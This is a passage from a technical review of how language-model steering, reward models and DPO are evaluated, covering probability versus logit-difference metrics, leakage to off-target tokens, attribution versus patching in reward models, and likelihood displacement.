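The off-target part compares the total probability of each pair and the probability of each neutral word. If the probe's value completely determines the concept's probability, the first term of the divergence is fixed, so minimising the whole divergence minimises the off-target part.

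Reversing the divergence to $D(P \parallel P_0)$ leads to ordinary steering instead. The concept term is then multiplied by the pairs' probability after steering, so moving probability to unrelated words can make the total smaller. The researchers say this is why ordinary steering leaks.

Both assumptions are strong. A sentence might make "aunt" much more likely than "uncle" without favouring "mother" over "father" to the same degree. Park and colleagues found that the assumption about the probe fails in practice. At the same probe value, representations along the dual path usually gave the target concept a lower probability than representations of real text did. The theorem is a reason to expect less leakage, but experiments are needed to check whether it happens.

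### Leakage in Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested both methods on Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions with images. MetaCLIP-2's softmax runs over a collection of images instead of tokens. The language concepts included changing verbs to the third person and translating English words into French. The image concepts included turning cats into dogs and carrots into broccoli.

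In one example, Gemma was given the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved a lot of probability to "to" along the way. Dual steering moved probability directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

Ordinary steering of the caption "a photo of one cat" towards "dog" produced, midway through, a top result showing a cat and a dog together. That picture should have stayed unlikely, because it isn't the dog version of any cat picture. Dual steering moved probability from a picture of a cat with a bicycle to a picture of a dog with a bicycle.

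The researchers compared the methods at equal probabilities of the target concept. They measured the total probability of the word or image pairs, the KL divergence of the off-target distribution, and changes in the ranking of off-target outputs. Overall, dual steering did better on all three.

Ordinary steering also preserved the off-target distribution when the pairs' total probability stayed roughly constant. This tends to happen when nearly all the probability starts on paired words and the probe scores those words above neutral ones. In the "father" example, if "friend" had started at 0.1% and the parents had kept the same odds, "friend" would have reached only 0.2% midway. A probe made from the difference between average representations often met this condition, although the ranking of off-target words could still shift considerably.

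All of these experiments changed the final representation, just before the softmax. People usually steer at earlier layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work.

### Are logit differences a poor measure of steering?

Earlier work on steering often checked logit differences. For example, a vector for gender should change the difference between "king" and "queen" but not the one between "king" and "King". Park and colleagues object that these differences can stay the same while probabilities change a lot, because the softmax also includes other tokens. (Component E in the earlier table raised Rome's lead over Paris but made London the most likely answer.) They add that the size of a logit difference isn't proportional to the change in probability, so they evaluate steering by probabilities.

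This objection is a good one against reporting one or two logit differences as if they described the whole output, but it is weaker against logits in general. The logit differences between every token and one fixed reference token determine all the probabilities, so the problem with component E comes from leaving London out.

Contributions to a logit difference also add up. A vector added at the last layer changes a given logit difference by the same amount on every prompt, and two vectors together change it by the sum of their separate effects. Neither holds for changes in probability. A researcher comparing vectors across prompts would learn more about the vectors from the logits, and more about what users will see from the probabilities.

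Dual steering uses both log-odds and probabilities. The probe's value is a log-odds, which determines how far to steer, while the KL divergence, computed from probabilities, determines the path.

### Carrying the output's geometry back to earlier layers

A vector added at an earlier layer passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the logits. If the vector $v$ is small, it changes the logits by about $Jv$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the rate of change of each logit with respect to each internal coordinate at that layer. Applying the variance formula to $Jv$ then gives the approximate size of the change in the output distribution.

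*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested this prediction at three depths in 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 measurements with small changes, the median ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, used the same calculation to extend the idea behind dual steering to intermediate layers. They chose the direction that produces a given change in the probe's value with the smallest predicted change in the output distribution, and recomputed it during steering. In tests on three kinds of verb ending, a version that ignored the output's geometry had more off-target divergence at the same concept probability, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The results for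 the two larger models cover only early and middle layers.

FishBack's advantage varied a lot between cases, and it beat every competing method in about two thirds of them. Its off-target measure is narrower than the one for dual steering, because it compares only the relative probabilities of words outside the concept. If steering moved probability from verbs to all other words in proportion to their existing probabilities, this measure would stay at zero. It would not detect the rise of "friend" to 50%, since "friend" is the only neutral word in that example.

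### Why the same vector works in one context and fails in another

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, carry a concept's probability back to earlier layers, not just the overall cost. They represent a concept by a set of tokens and write $r$ for a list with 1 for each token in the set and 0 for the rest. For a small vector $v$, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

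$$\text{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability. They name the three factors:

- Capacity, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the vector changes the output at all. Its square is the variance in the cost formula.
- Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r)$, depends only on the concept's current probability $P$ and equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$.
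- Alignment, $\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$, is how well the logit shifts favour the concept's tokens over others.

For a vector that adds a small amount only to Rome's logit, capacity per unit is 0.472, responsiveness is 0.472 and alignment is 1. Their product is 0.223, which equals $p(1-p)$, the rate at which Rome's probability changes with its logit.

A position can have high capacity but low alignment. In one example, the researchers added a vector for "green" at different positions in the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier ones, but an alignment of only 0.14. The earlier word "green" had an alignment of 0.88, and adding the vector there had a 3.2 times larger predicted effect on the final probability of "green" than adding it at the last position.

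They then tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. When the other two factors were high, low capacity cut the gain in the concept's probability by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. Low alignment could make the vector suppress the concept it was meant to promote. The best direction for a concept also depended heavily on context. In most of the models, the best directions in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

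This suggests that a fixed steering vector is often a poor compromise between contexts. Shafran and Geva improved steering with linear probes by restricting the probes to high-capacity directions. The median improvement ranged from 17% to 118% depending on the model, while the probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

The finding about responsiveness depends more on which output quantity is measured. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability gained through steering went to tokens that were already among the most likely 2.5%. The researchers conclude that steering mainly promotes outputs that the context already supports. That is right about what the model will write, but the softmax alone would produce much of this pattern. If steering multiplies the odds of every concept token by 10, a token at 5% gains 29 percentage points, while a token at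 one in a million gains less than a thousandth of a point. Random vectors gave the same pattern, which also suggests that it comes from the starting probabilities rather than the vectors. The two tokens respond equally in log-odds, so a vector with a negligible effect on probability may still be acting on the concept. A second vector or a few examples in the prompt could make that effect visible.

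## Do measures of steering success agree?

A steering vector can look successful on one measure and useless on another. On a single two-option question, the logit difference and the two options' relative probability always agree on whether the vector helped. But their averages over many questions can rank two vectors in opposite orders. Multiple-choice scores also sometimes disagree with grades of the text the steered model writes.

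Studies of steering use six main measures:

- The logit difference between two answer letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, subtract the undesired letter's logit from the desired letter's.
- The desired letter's probability as a share of the two letters' total. Panickssery and colleagues used this when they introduced contrastive activation addition, a popular way to build steering vectors.
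- The probability of a target token among the whole vocabulary, as used by Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*.
- The log-odds that a response starts with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues used this in their 2024 work on a single direction that controls refusal.
- The likelihood of complete answers written in advance, as used by Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*.
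- A grade that another language model gives to the generated text, as used by Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*.

### Vectors that work on average and fail on many questions

Contrastive activation addition runs the model on each multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the letter of the desired answer and once by the other letter. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. Tan and colleagues built such vectors for 40 datasets, each testing a behaviour such as power-seeking, and applied them to Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they averaged the logit difference, the desired letter's logit minus the other's, over the test questions, then fitted a line through the averages. The slope of this line, which they call the steerability, is how much the logit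 difference rises per unit of strength. Newer work such as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this slope.

Tan and colleagues found that the slopes varied widely across individual questions. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering pushed the model away from the desired answer. The answer format was part of the cause. In some datasets the model was easier to steer when the desired answer was "A", and in others when it was "B", even though the researchers had balanced the letters when building the vectors.

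For example, suppose a vector adds 1 to the desired answer's lead but also favours "A" over "B" by 2. The lead then rises by 3 when "A" is the desired answer and falls by 1 when "B" is. If each is the desired answer equally often, the average gain is 1, even though the lead falls on half of the questions.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 such datasets on the same Llama model. It reported the average change in logit difference, the share of questions on which the logit difference fell, and each dataset's rank by slope. Steering lowered the logit difference on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun also built the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, but this share stayed between 29% and 43%. On the six most steerable datasets, the average gain was 2.1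 to 3.2 logits, and the logit difference still fell on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions.

### Which statistics survive a change of scale?

If only two letters count, the desired letter's share of their probability depends on nothing but the logit difference, $d$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Tan and colleagues note that $q$ always rises with $d$, so the two measures rank outcomes the same way for any one question. Both measures therefore give the same share of questions that steering pushed the wrong way, and the same share on which the desired letter is more likely than the other. The slope for one question also has the same sign on both, provided that the logit difference moves in only one direction as the steering strength increases.

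However, average logit differences and average probabilities can rank steering vectors differently. For example, suppose two prompts have logit differences of −6 and −1 between a target token and an alternative. Vector X moves the first prompt to −2 and leaves the second unchanged, while vector Y leaves the first unchanged and moves the second to +1. X raises the average logit difference more (by 2, compared with 1 for Y), but Y raises the target's average probability more (by about 0.23, compared with 0.06 for X), when probabilities are normalized over the two tokens.

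| Measure, over both prompts | Vector X | Vector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in logit difference | 2 | 1 |
| Average rise in two-option probability | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Average rise in the logarithm of that probability | 1.94 | 0.50 |
| Prompts where the answer changes | 0 | 1 |

X had the larger effect on the logits, but Y had the larger effect on what the model would answer. The ranking by probability also depends on the steering strength. If both vectors act linearly on the logit difference, doubling the strength brings that difference to +2 on X's prompt and +3 on Y's. The average rise in probability is then 0.44 for X and 0.34 for Y, so X ranks higher on both measures.

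Slopes have the same problem when datasets start from different logit differences, since a gain of 1 logit adds far more probability near even odds than at a logit difference of −6. Tan and colleagues found that the datasets ranked similarly in the two models, with a correlation of 0.77. That ranking might change if slopes were measured in probability, but their finding that steering often backfires on individual questions wouldn't change much.

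An effect can change sign when the probability is computed over the whole vocabulary rather than just two tokens. Component E in the three-token example raised Rome's lead over Paris but made Rome less likely, because it raised London even more. A steering vector could similarly raise "A" relative to "B" but make "A" less likely, if it made the model prefer to start a sentence with "I". Tan and colleagues justified using only two logits by checking that those of "A" and "B" were consistently the two highest. Strong steering could change this, so the check is worth repeating on the steered model.

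### What a probability measure favours

To predict which concepts a vector can steer, Billa applies the model's unembedding matrix at an intermediate layer and counts how often the right answer already ranks first. Billa measures steering success as the rise in the target token's probability, taken over the whole vocabulary. Across 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, the predictor's highest value at any layer correlated with the largest rise in probability at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model.

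Billa points out that concepts with a predictor near zero also had a rise near zero, which inflates the correlation. Among concepts that scored above 10% on the predictor, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the five models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three.

A vector can shift an unlikely target's log-odds substantially while barely changing its probability, so Billa's measure favours targets that were already fairly likely. The predictor also doesn't count an answer until it ranks first, so the two numbers may agree partly because both have a floor. Predicting the change in log-odds would be a harder test.

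Gender was an exception to the pattern. It scored 50% on the predictor, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa argues that the probability was already about 0.4, which left little room for improvement. This isn't convincing if most prompts were near 0.4, because probability is almost as sensitive to changes in log-odds there as it can be. A gain of 1 in log-odds would have raised it to 0.64, and the observed rise corresponds to a gain of just 0.05. The explanation could still hold if 0.4 was the average of some prompts near zero and others near one.

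In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) chose a logarithmic measure to avoid this kind of floor. Shi asked models whether actions were acceptable, then took the log of the total probability of "acceptable", "yes" and their capitalised forms, and subtracted the log of the total probability of the opposite words. "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the questions, so changes in probability would have been tiny.

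Shi steered Qwen2.5-7B along a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about consequences. The average shift in each of four groups of questions was between 0.6 and 2.9, but overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. As with vector X, a large shift can leave the answer unchanged. Accuracy isn't a pure measure of steering here either, because "unacceptable" was the correct answer to half of the questions.

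### Scoring desired and undesired answers separately

Steering can increase the logit difference by raising the logit of the desired answer or by lowering the logit of the other one. To separate these effects for complete answers, Pres and colleagues measured how steering changed the likelihood that Llama 2 7B Chat assigned to two kinds of answer. For each of 50 open-ended prompts per behaviour, GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it.

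The next table covers the quarter of answers where the unsteered model's preference for the desired behaviour was weakest. Pres and colleagues rescaled the likelihoods of the steered and unsteered models separately, so the numbers don't convert into probabilities. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Behaviour steered towards | Change for desired answers | Change for undesired answers | Change in the gap |
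|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, by editing selected attention heads | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Less hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| More hallucination | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to its goals) | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Myopia (preferring immediate rewards) | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

The last three vectors widened the gap by the same amount, so a single difference score would rate them equally. But the myopia vector made the myopic answers less likely, and the gap widened only because the farsighted answers lost more. Suppressing the undesired answers may be enough when the goal is to reduce toxic text, but not when it is to produce a particular behaviour, because the probability may have gone to answers that nobody tested. The test is also limited because GPT-4 wrote the answers, and Llama might never have written anything like them.

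Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, kept the logit difference but added a separate penalty for disturbing the rest of the output. One of their tasks gives the model a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Paris, then asks for the capital. The intervention should put "Berlin" ahead of "Paris" when applied in one direction and "Paris" ahead of "Berlin" when reversed. Their effectiveness score measures the shortfall, which is how far the wrong token still leads, and gives no extra credit once the right one is ahead. On the two prompts in the earlier example, X would cut the average shortfall from 3.5 to 1.5 and Y only to 3, even though only Y changed an answer.

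Their penalty is the KL divergence between the steered and original outputs, and they found a trade-off between it and effectiveness. Some of that trade-off follows from how the penalty is defined. If an intervention swapped the probabilities of "Berlin" (90%) and "Paris" (5%) and left every other token's probability unchanged, the divergence would still be 2.46 nats. A measure of leakage to unrelated tokens would have to exclude the two answers.

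### Grading the text itself

Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 grade the responses from 0 to 100. The grades covered how well each response showed the trait, how coherent it was and how relevant it was to the question. They compared steering with simply telling the model whom to imitate or how to behave:

| Category | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
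|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering greatly reduced text quality. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, compared with about 80. As steering strength increased, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. For most behaviours, the slope of the trait score over strengths from 1 to 20 was negative, even though steering worked at a moderate strength. A straight-line slope is therefore a poor summary of scores for graded text, even if it suits logit differences over a narrow range.

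A logit difference can also keep improving while the text gets worse. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) found that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic.

Grades can also miss real changes because each one depends on a single sampled response. In an example from Pres and colleagues, a farsighted person is choosing between a new car now and a better one in a year. After being steered towards myopia, the model wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option, which looks like a failure. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and "shorter" and "short" had a combined 16%, so another sample could easily have been myopic.

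### The same vectors on multiple-choice questions and free text

Tan and colleagues considered free text the setting that ultimately matters, but used multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to score objectively. They cited earlier findings that results in the two settings usually agree. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) supports this for comparisons between methods. Taking the average difference in activations gave the best vectors for most datasets on multiple-choice questions, and also when GPT-4 graded free text. The method in *Where to Steer* (2026), which chooses the layer separately for each input, also improved average steerability on both kinds of task.

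Agreement is weaker on whether a given vector works. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors for three behaviours on two models, using three language models as judges. The judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180 responses. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) graded free text for the same three behaviours:

| Behaviour | Multiple choice, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* | Change in free-text grade, same study | Free-text grade without and with steering, *How Far Can You Steer?* |
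|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Gain | +1.60 | 1.86 → 2.08 |
| Sycophancy | No gain | +1.11 | 2.29 → 2.77 |
| Refusal | Large gain | −0.13 | 2.62 → 2.51 |

In both studies, steering towards refusal greatly increased the choice of refusing answers in the multiple-choice test but did not increase refusal in free text. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the sycophancy vector worked in free text but not in the multiple-choice test, so a researcher who relied on multiple-choice questions would have discarded it. The hallucination result is less secure because, in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering away from hallucination also raised the grade to about 2.08, which suggests that the vector disrupted the model in both directions.

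Part of the difference may come from how researchers build the vectors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that a multiple-choice answer has one obvious token for recording activations, but a written response doesn't. A vector built from activations at the answer letter may reflect how the model picks a letter as much as how it behaves.

These comparisons change both the task and the readout, so they can't show how much the choice between logits and probabilities matters. No published study seems to have ranked a large set of steering vectors by both average logit difference and average probability on the same questions. For two-option questions, this would need no new experiments, because both averages can be calculated from the logit differences that Tan et al. and Braun computed.

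## What should be explained in a reward model and in preference training?

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Those choices determine the difference between the two rewards but neither reward alone, so the difference is usually the right number to explain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same choices to train a language model without a separate reward model. Its loss also depends on a difference, but between log-probabilities, and the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely.

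### A reward has no fixed zero

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. For answers A and B to the same prompt, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives it as

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

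The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, is a softmax over the two answers with the rewards as logits. With only two options, the log-odds equal the logit difference, $r_A - r_B$. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ over pairs in which people chose A.

As with logits, adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the predicted preference. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because every comparison is between answers to one prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences, and they lead to the same best language model in the usual reinforcement learning set-up, which maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

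We can't tell from a reward of 5 alone whether an answer is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single reward has no probabilistic meaning of its own, and that uses such as safety filters need an extra calibration step to turn it into a probability.

The constant is a problem when someone compares rewards across prompts. Lambert describes two ways to select answers for further training, which are to keep the best answer to each prompt or to keep the answers with the highest rewards overall. In an example with five prompts and four answers to each, the five highest rewards include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.5 to every reward for the fifth prompt would not change any predicted preference or the best answer to each prompt, but at least three of the top five answers overall would then come from the fifth prompt.

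Some reward scores have a meaningful zero. Developers train outcome reward models on whether an answer is correct, without comparing answers. The sigmoid of such a model's score is the probability that the answer is correct, so a score of zero means even odds. The raw score is already a log-odds, so it is reasonable to explain it directly.

### Reward, difference or preference probability?

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected answer a score of 1. The difference is 2, so the model's predicted probability that the first answer is preferred is 88%. The table shows how much three features would add to the difference, and how much they would change the preference probability if the difference started at 8 instead.

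| Feature | Preferred answer's reward | Rejected answer's reward | Difference | Preference probability, starting from 2 | Preference probability, starting from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the preferred answer | +1 | 0 | +1 | +7.2 points | +0.02 points |
| Takes 1 from the rejected answer | 0 | −1 | +1 | +7.2 points | +0.02 points |
| Adds 1 to both | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature in the second row raises the preference probability only by suppressing the competing answer's reward. This is easier to spot in a reward model than in a language model, because a reward model scores each answer in a separate run and the researcher can compare the two rewards.

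The distinction between support and suppression depends partly on the arbitrary constant in the reward. If one network adds 1 to the score of every polite answer and another subtracts 1 from the score of every impolite one, the two can predict the same preferences. To say which answers politeness affects, we need a reference, such as a neutral answer to the same prompt.

Existing methods differ in which number they explain. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) traces a single answer's reward to a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *SAFER* (2025) selects the features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected answers, then uses GPT-4o to identify which of them concern safety. A feature equally active on both answers could dominate an explanation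 of the reward, but *SAFER* would not select it.

The preference probability is useful for predicting how often people will choose an answer, but it is a poor number to divide among features because it saturates, as the table's last column shows. The training loss saturates too, so pairs whose rewards are already far apart contribute little.

### Rebuilding the tools for a single output

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted standard interpretability tools to reward models. These tools normally finish by multiplying an internal vector by the unembedding matrix. A reward model has a single vector $w$ in place of that matrix. If $h$ is the final residual stream at the answer's last token, then

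$$r = w\cdot h + b = b + w\cdot x_0 + \sum_c w\cdot x_c$$

where $x_0$ is the initial embedding, $x_c$ is what component $c$ added and $b$ is a constant.

| Tool | In a language model | In *reward-lens* |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer | Takes the dot product of an intermediate layer with $w$ and compares the two answers |
| Direct attribution | Gives each component's share of a token's logit | Gives each component's share of the reward, $w\cdot x_c$ |
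| Activation patching | Swaps an activation between two prompts and measures the change in the output | Swaps an activation between two answers and measures the change in reward |

Nadaf tried the tools on two open reward models, each built on a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward has one reward vector. ArmoRM predicts 19 separate qualities and weights them differently for each prompt, so by default the library uses the average of the 19 vectors as $w$. The tests used about 695 answer pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

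In Skywork, the difference between the two answers' rewards reached half its final value about 90% of the way through the network, whether the pair tested helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM this happened earlier, at 64% to 78% on average, and varied much more between pairs. For helpfulness, safety and correctness, attribution also ranked the last feed-forward block among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models.

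Patching gave a different picture. Nadaf took one pair from each of those three categories, put the rejected answer's activations into the preferred answer's run, and compared the resulting effects with the attributions over all 64 attention and feed-forward layers. If attribution predicted patching effects perfectly, the rank correlation would be 1:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
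| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Mean | −0.26 | −0.03 |

These six numbers are rough because there is only one pair per category, but none of them suggests that attribution predicts patching effects well. On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, attribution ranked the last three feed-forward blocks highest, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. Patching those blocks had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the reward by 30.31.

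Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, arguing that other components can make up for a late block but not for an early one. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last block, because only the final normalisation comes after it. If the 5.60 is a share of one answer's reward, a simpler possibility is that the block adds about the same amount to both answers' rewards. It would then dominate the attribution of the reward, but swapping it between the answers would change little. Attributing the reward difference instead would give the block a score near zero, in agreement with patching.

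The effect of the first block also looks suspiciously large. On helpfulness pairs, Skywork's rewards for the two answers differed by only 6.4 on average. A patch that only made the preferred answer resemble the rejected one should change the reward by about that much, so a change of 30 suggests that the patch disrupted the model's computation. The two answers are different texts, so their activations don't line up word for word, and mixing them at the first layer disturbs all later layers.

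The question of which readout to use also arises for steering. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and added them to the residual stream. In Skywork, all six raised the reward almost linearly, including "confidence" (by 0.77 per unit of strength) and "hedging" (by 0.71). Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so much of the rise probably comes from something the directions share. Adding that shared part to both answers might raise both rewards without changing the preference. When Nadaf compared answers that differed in confidence, Skywork gave the confident versions lower rewards, although this test used only two pairs.

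Skywork's rewards also show how quickly the preference probability flattens as the reward difference grows. On safety pairs, the rewards differed by 9.4 on average, which corresponds to a preference of 99.99%. Removing a component worth 3 units would lower that by only 0.16 percentage points. ArmoRM's differences averaged between 0.02 and 0.10, which the same sigmoid would turn into preferences of 50.5% to 52.5%, even though the model chose the right answer in 94.2% of a set of diagnostic pairs. Its scores are on a different scale and need to be converted before the sigmoid gives a meaningful probability.

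### From rewards to log-probabilities

DPO removes the reward model by writing the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual reinforcement learning goal, which is to maximise the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model (normally the model before preference training). The best possible model $\pi$ for a reward function $r$ is

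$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term would be very expensive to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model. Writing $y^+$ for the preferred answer and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

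$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The term in brackets is the margin, which measures how much the preferred answer's lead in log-probability has grown since training began. Each answer's half of the margin, multiplied by $\beta$, is that answer's implicit reward.

The loss depends only on the margin, so it stays the same if both answers' log-probabilities fall by 10. A shared shift is harmless for a reward function because it applies to every answer to the prompt. But a preference dataset usually contains only two answers per prompt, and the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one. When both answers become less likely, other answers become more likely, and the loss doesn't constrain which ones.

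As in reward-model training, pairs with small margins get the most gradient weight. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) added up each pair's gradient weight while training GPT-2 models on 1,000 pairs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the top tenth of pairs held 40% to 44% of the total weight, up from about 11% at the start.

### Where the lost probability goes

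A training step that widens the margin between the preferred and rejected answers doesn't have to make the preferred answer less likely. Suppose a model answers with a single token and is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". If training could change each logit independently, it would raise the logit for "No", lower the logit for "Never" by the same amount and leave the logit for "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would become more likely.

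A language model computes all its logits from the same internal vector, so training can't move them one at a time. Suppose each token's unembedding vector has two coordinates, and the first runs from "no" to "yes". "Never" is at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2, and "Never" and "No" have the same second coordinate. To increase the lead of "No" over "Never", gradient descent moves the internal vector along the difference between their unembedding vectors, $(1, 0)$, which points towards the "yes" end of the first coordinate. Moving it by $s$ changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by $-s$, $-2s$ and $+2s$.

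Starting from logits of 4, 3 and 1, with $\beta = 1$, this gives:

| Movement | Lead of "No" over "Never" in log-probability | DPO loss | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.58 | 71.8% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.47 | 69.1% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 46.8% | 6.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.13 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 95.0% |

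The loss falls at every step, yet the model ends up answering "Yes". With independent logits, the same lead of 3 would have given "No" a probability of 94%.

The preferred answer's small rise before its fall also appears in practice. *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards while training models that handle both images and text. Under DPO, the preferred answer's reward rose briefly, then declined for the rest of training, while the rejected answer's fell further.

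### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can lower the loss while also lowering the average log-probability of the preferred answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse, for example if they have the opposite meaning.

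Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, training on many examples, answers of more than one token, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. They trained on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the model to give the preferred token, then ran DPO. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts:

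| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 96% → 27% | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 77% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
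| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

In the third "Yes" over "No" result, much of the probability went to the same word with different capitalization or a space in front, so adding up the probabilities of all the variants would have shown a less dramatic change. In the "No" over "Never" rows, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Displacement also occurred without the initial fine-tuning, so it wasn't only because the probability started near 100% and had little room to rise.

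Their explanation works like the "No" and "Never" example. Treating the internal vectors as freely trainable, they show that during DPO on a single pair, each other token $z$ changes at a rate of

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z\mid x) \;=\; k\, u_z\cdot(u_{+} - u_{-}) + C$$

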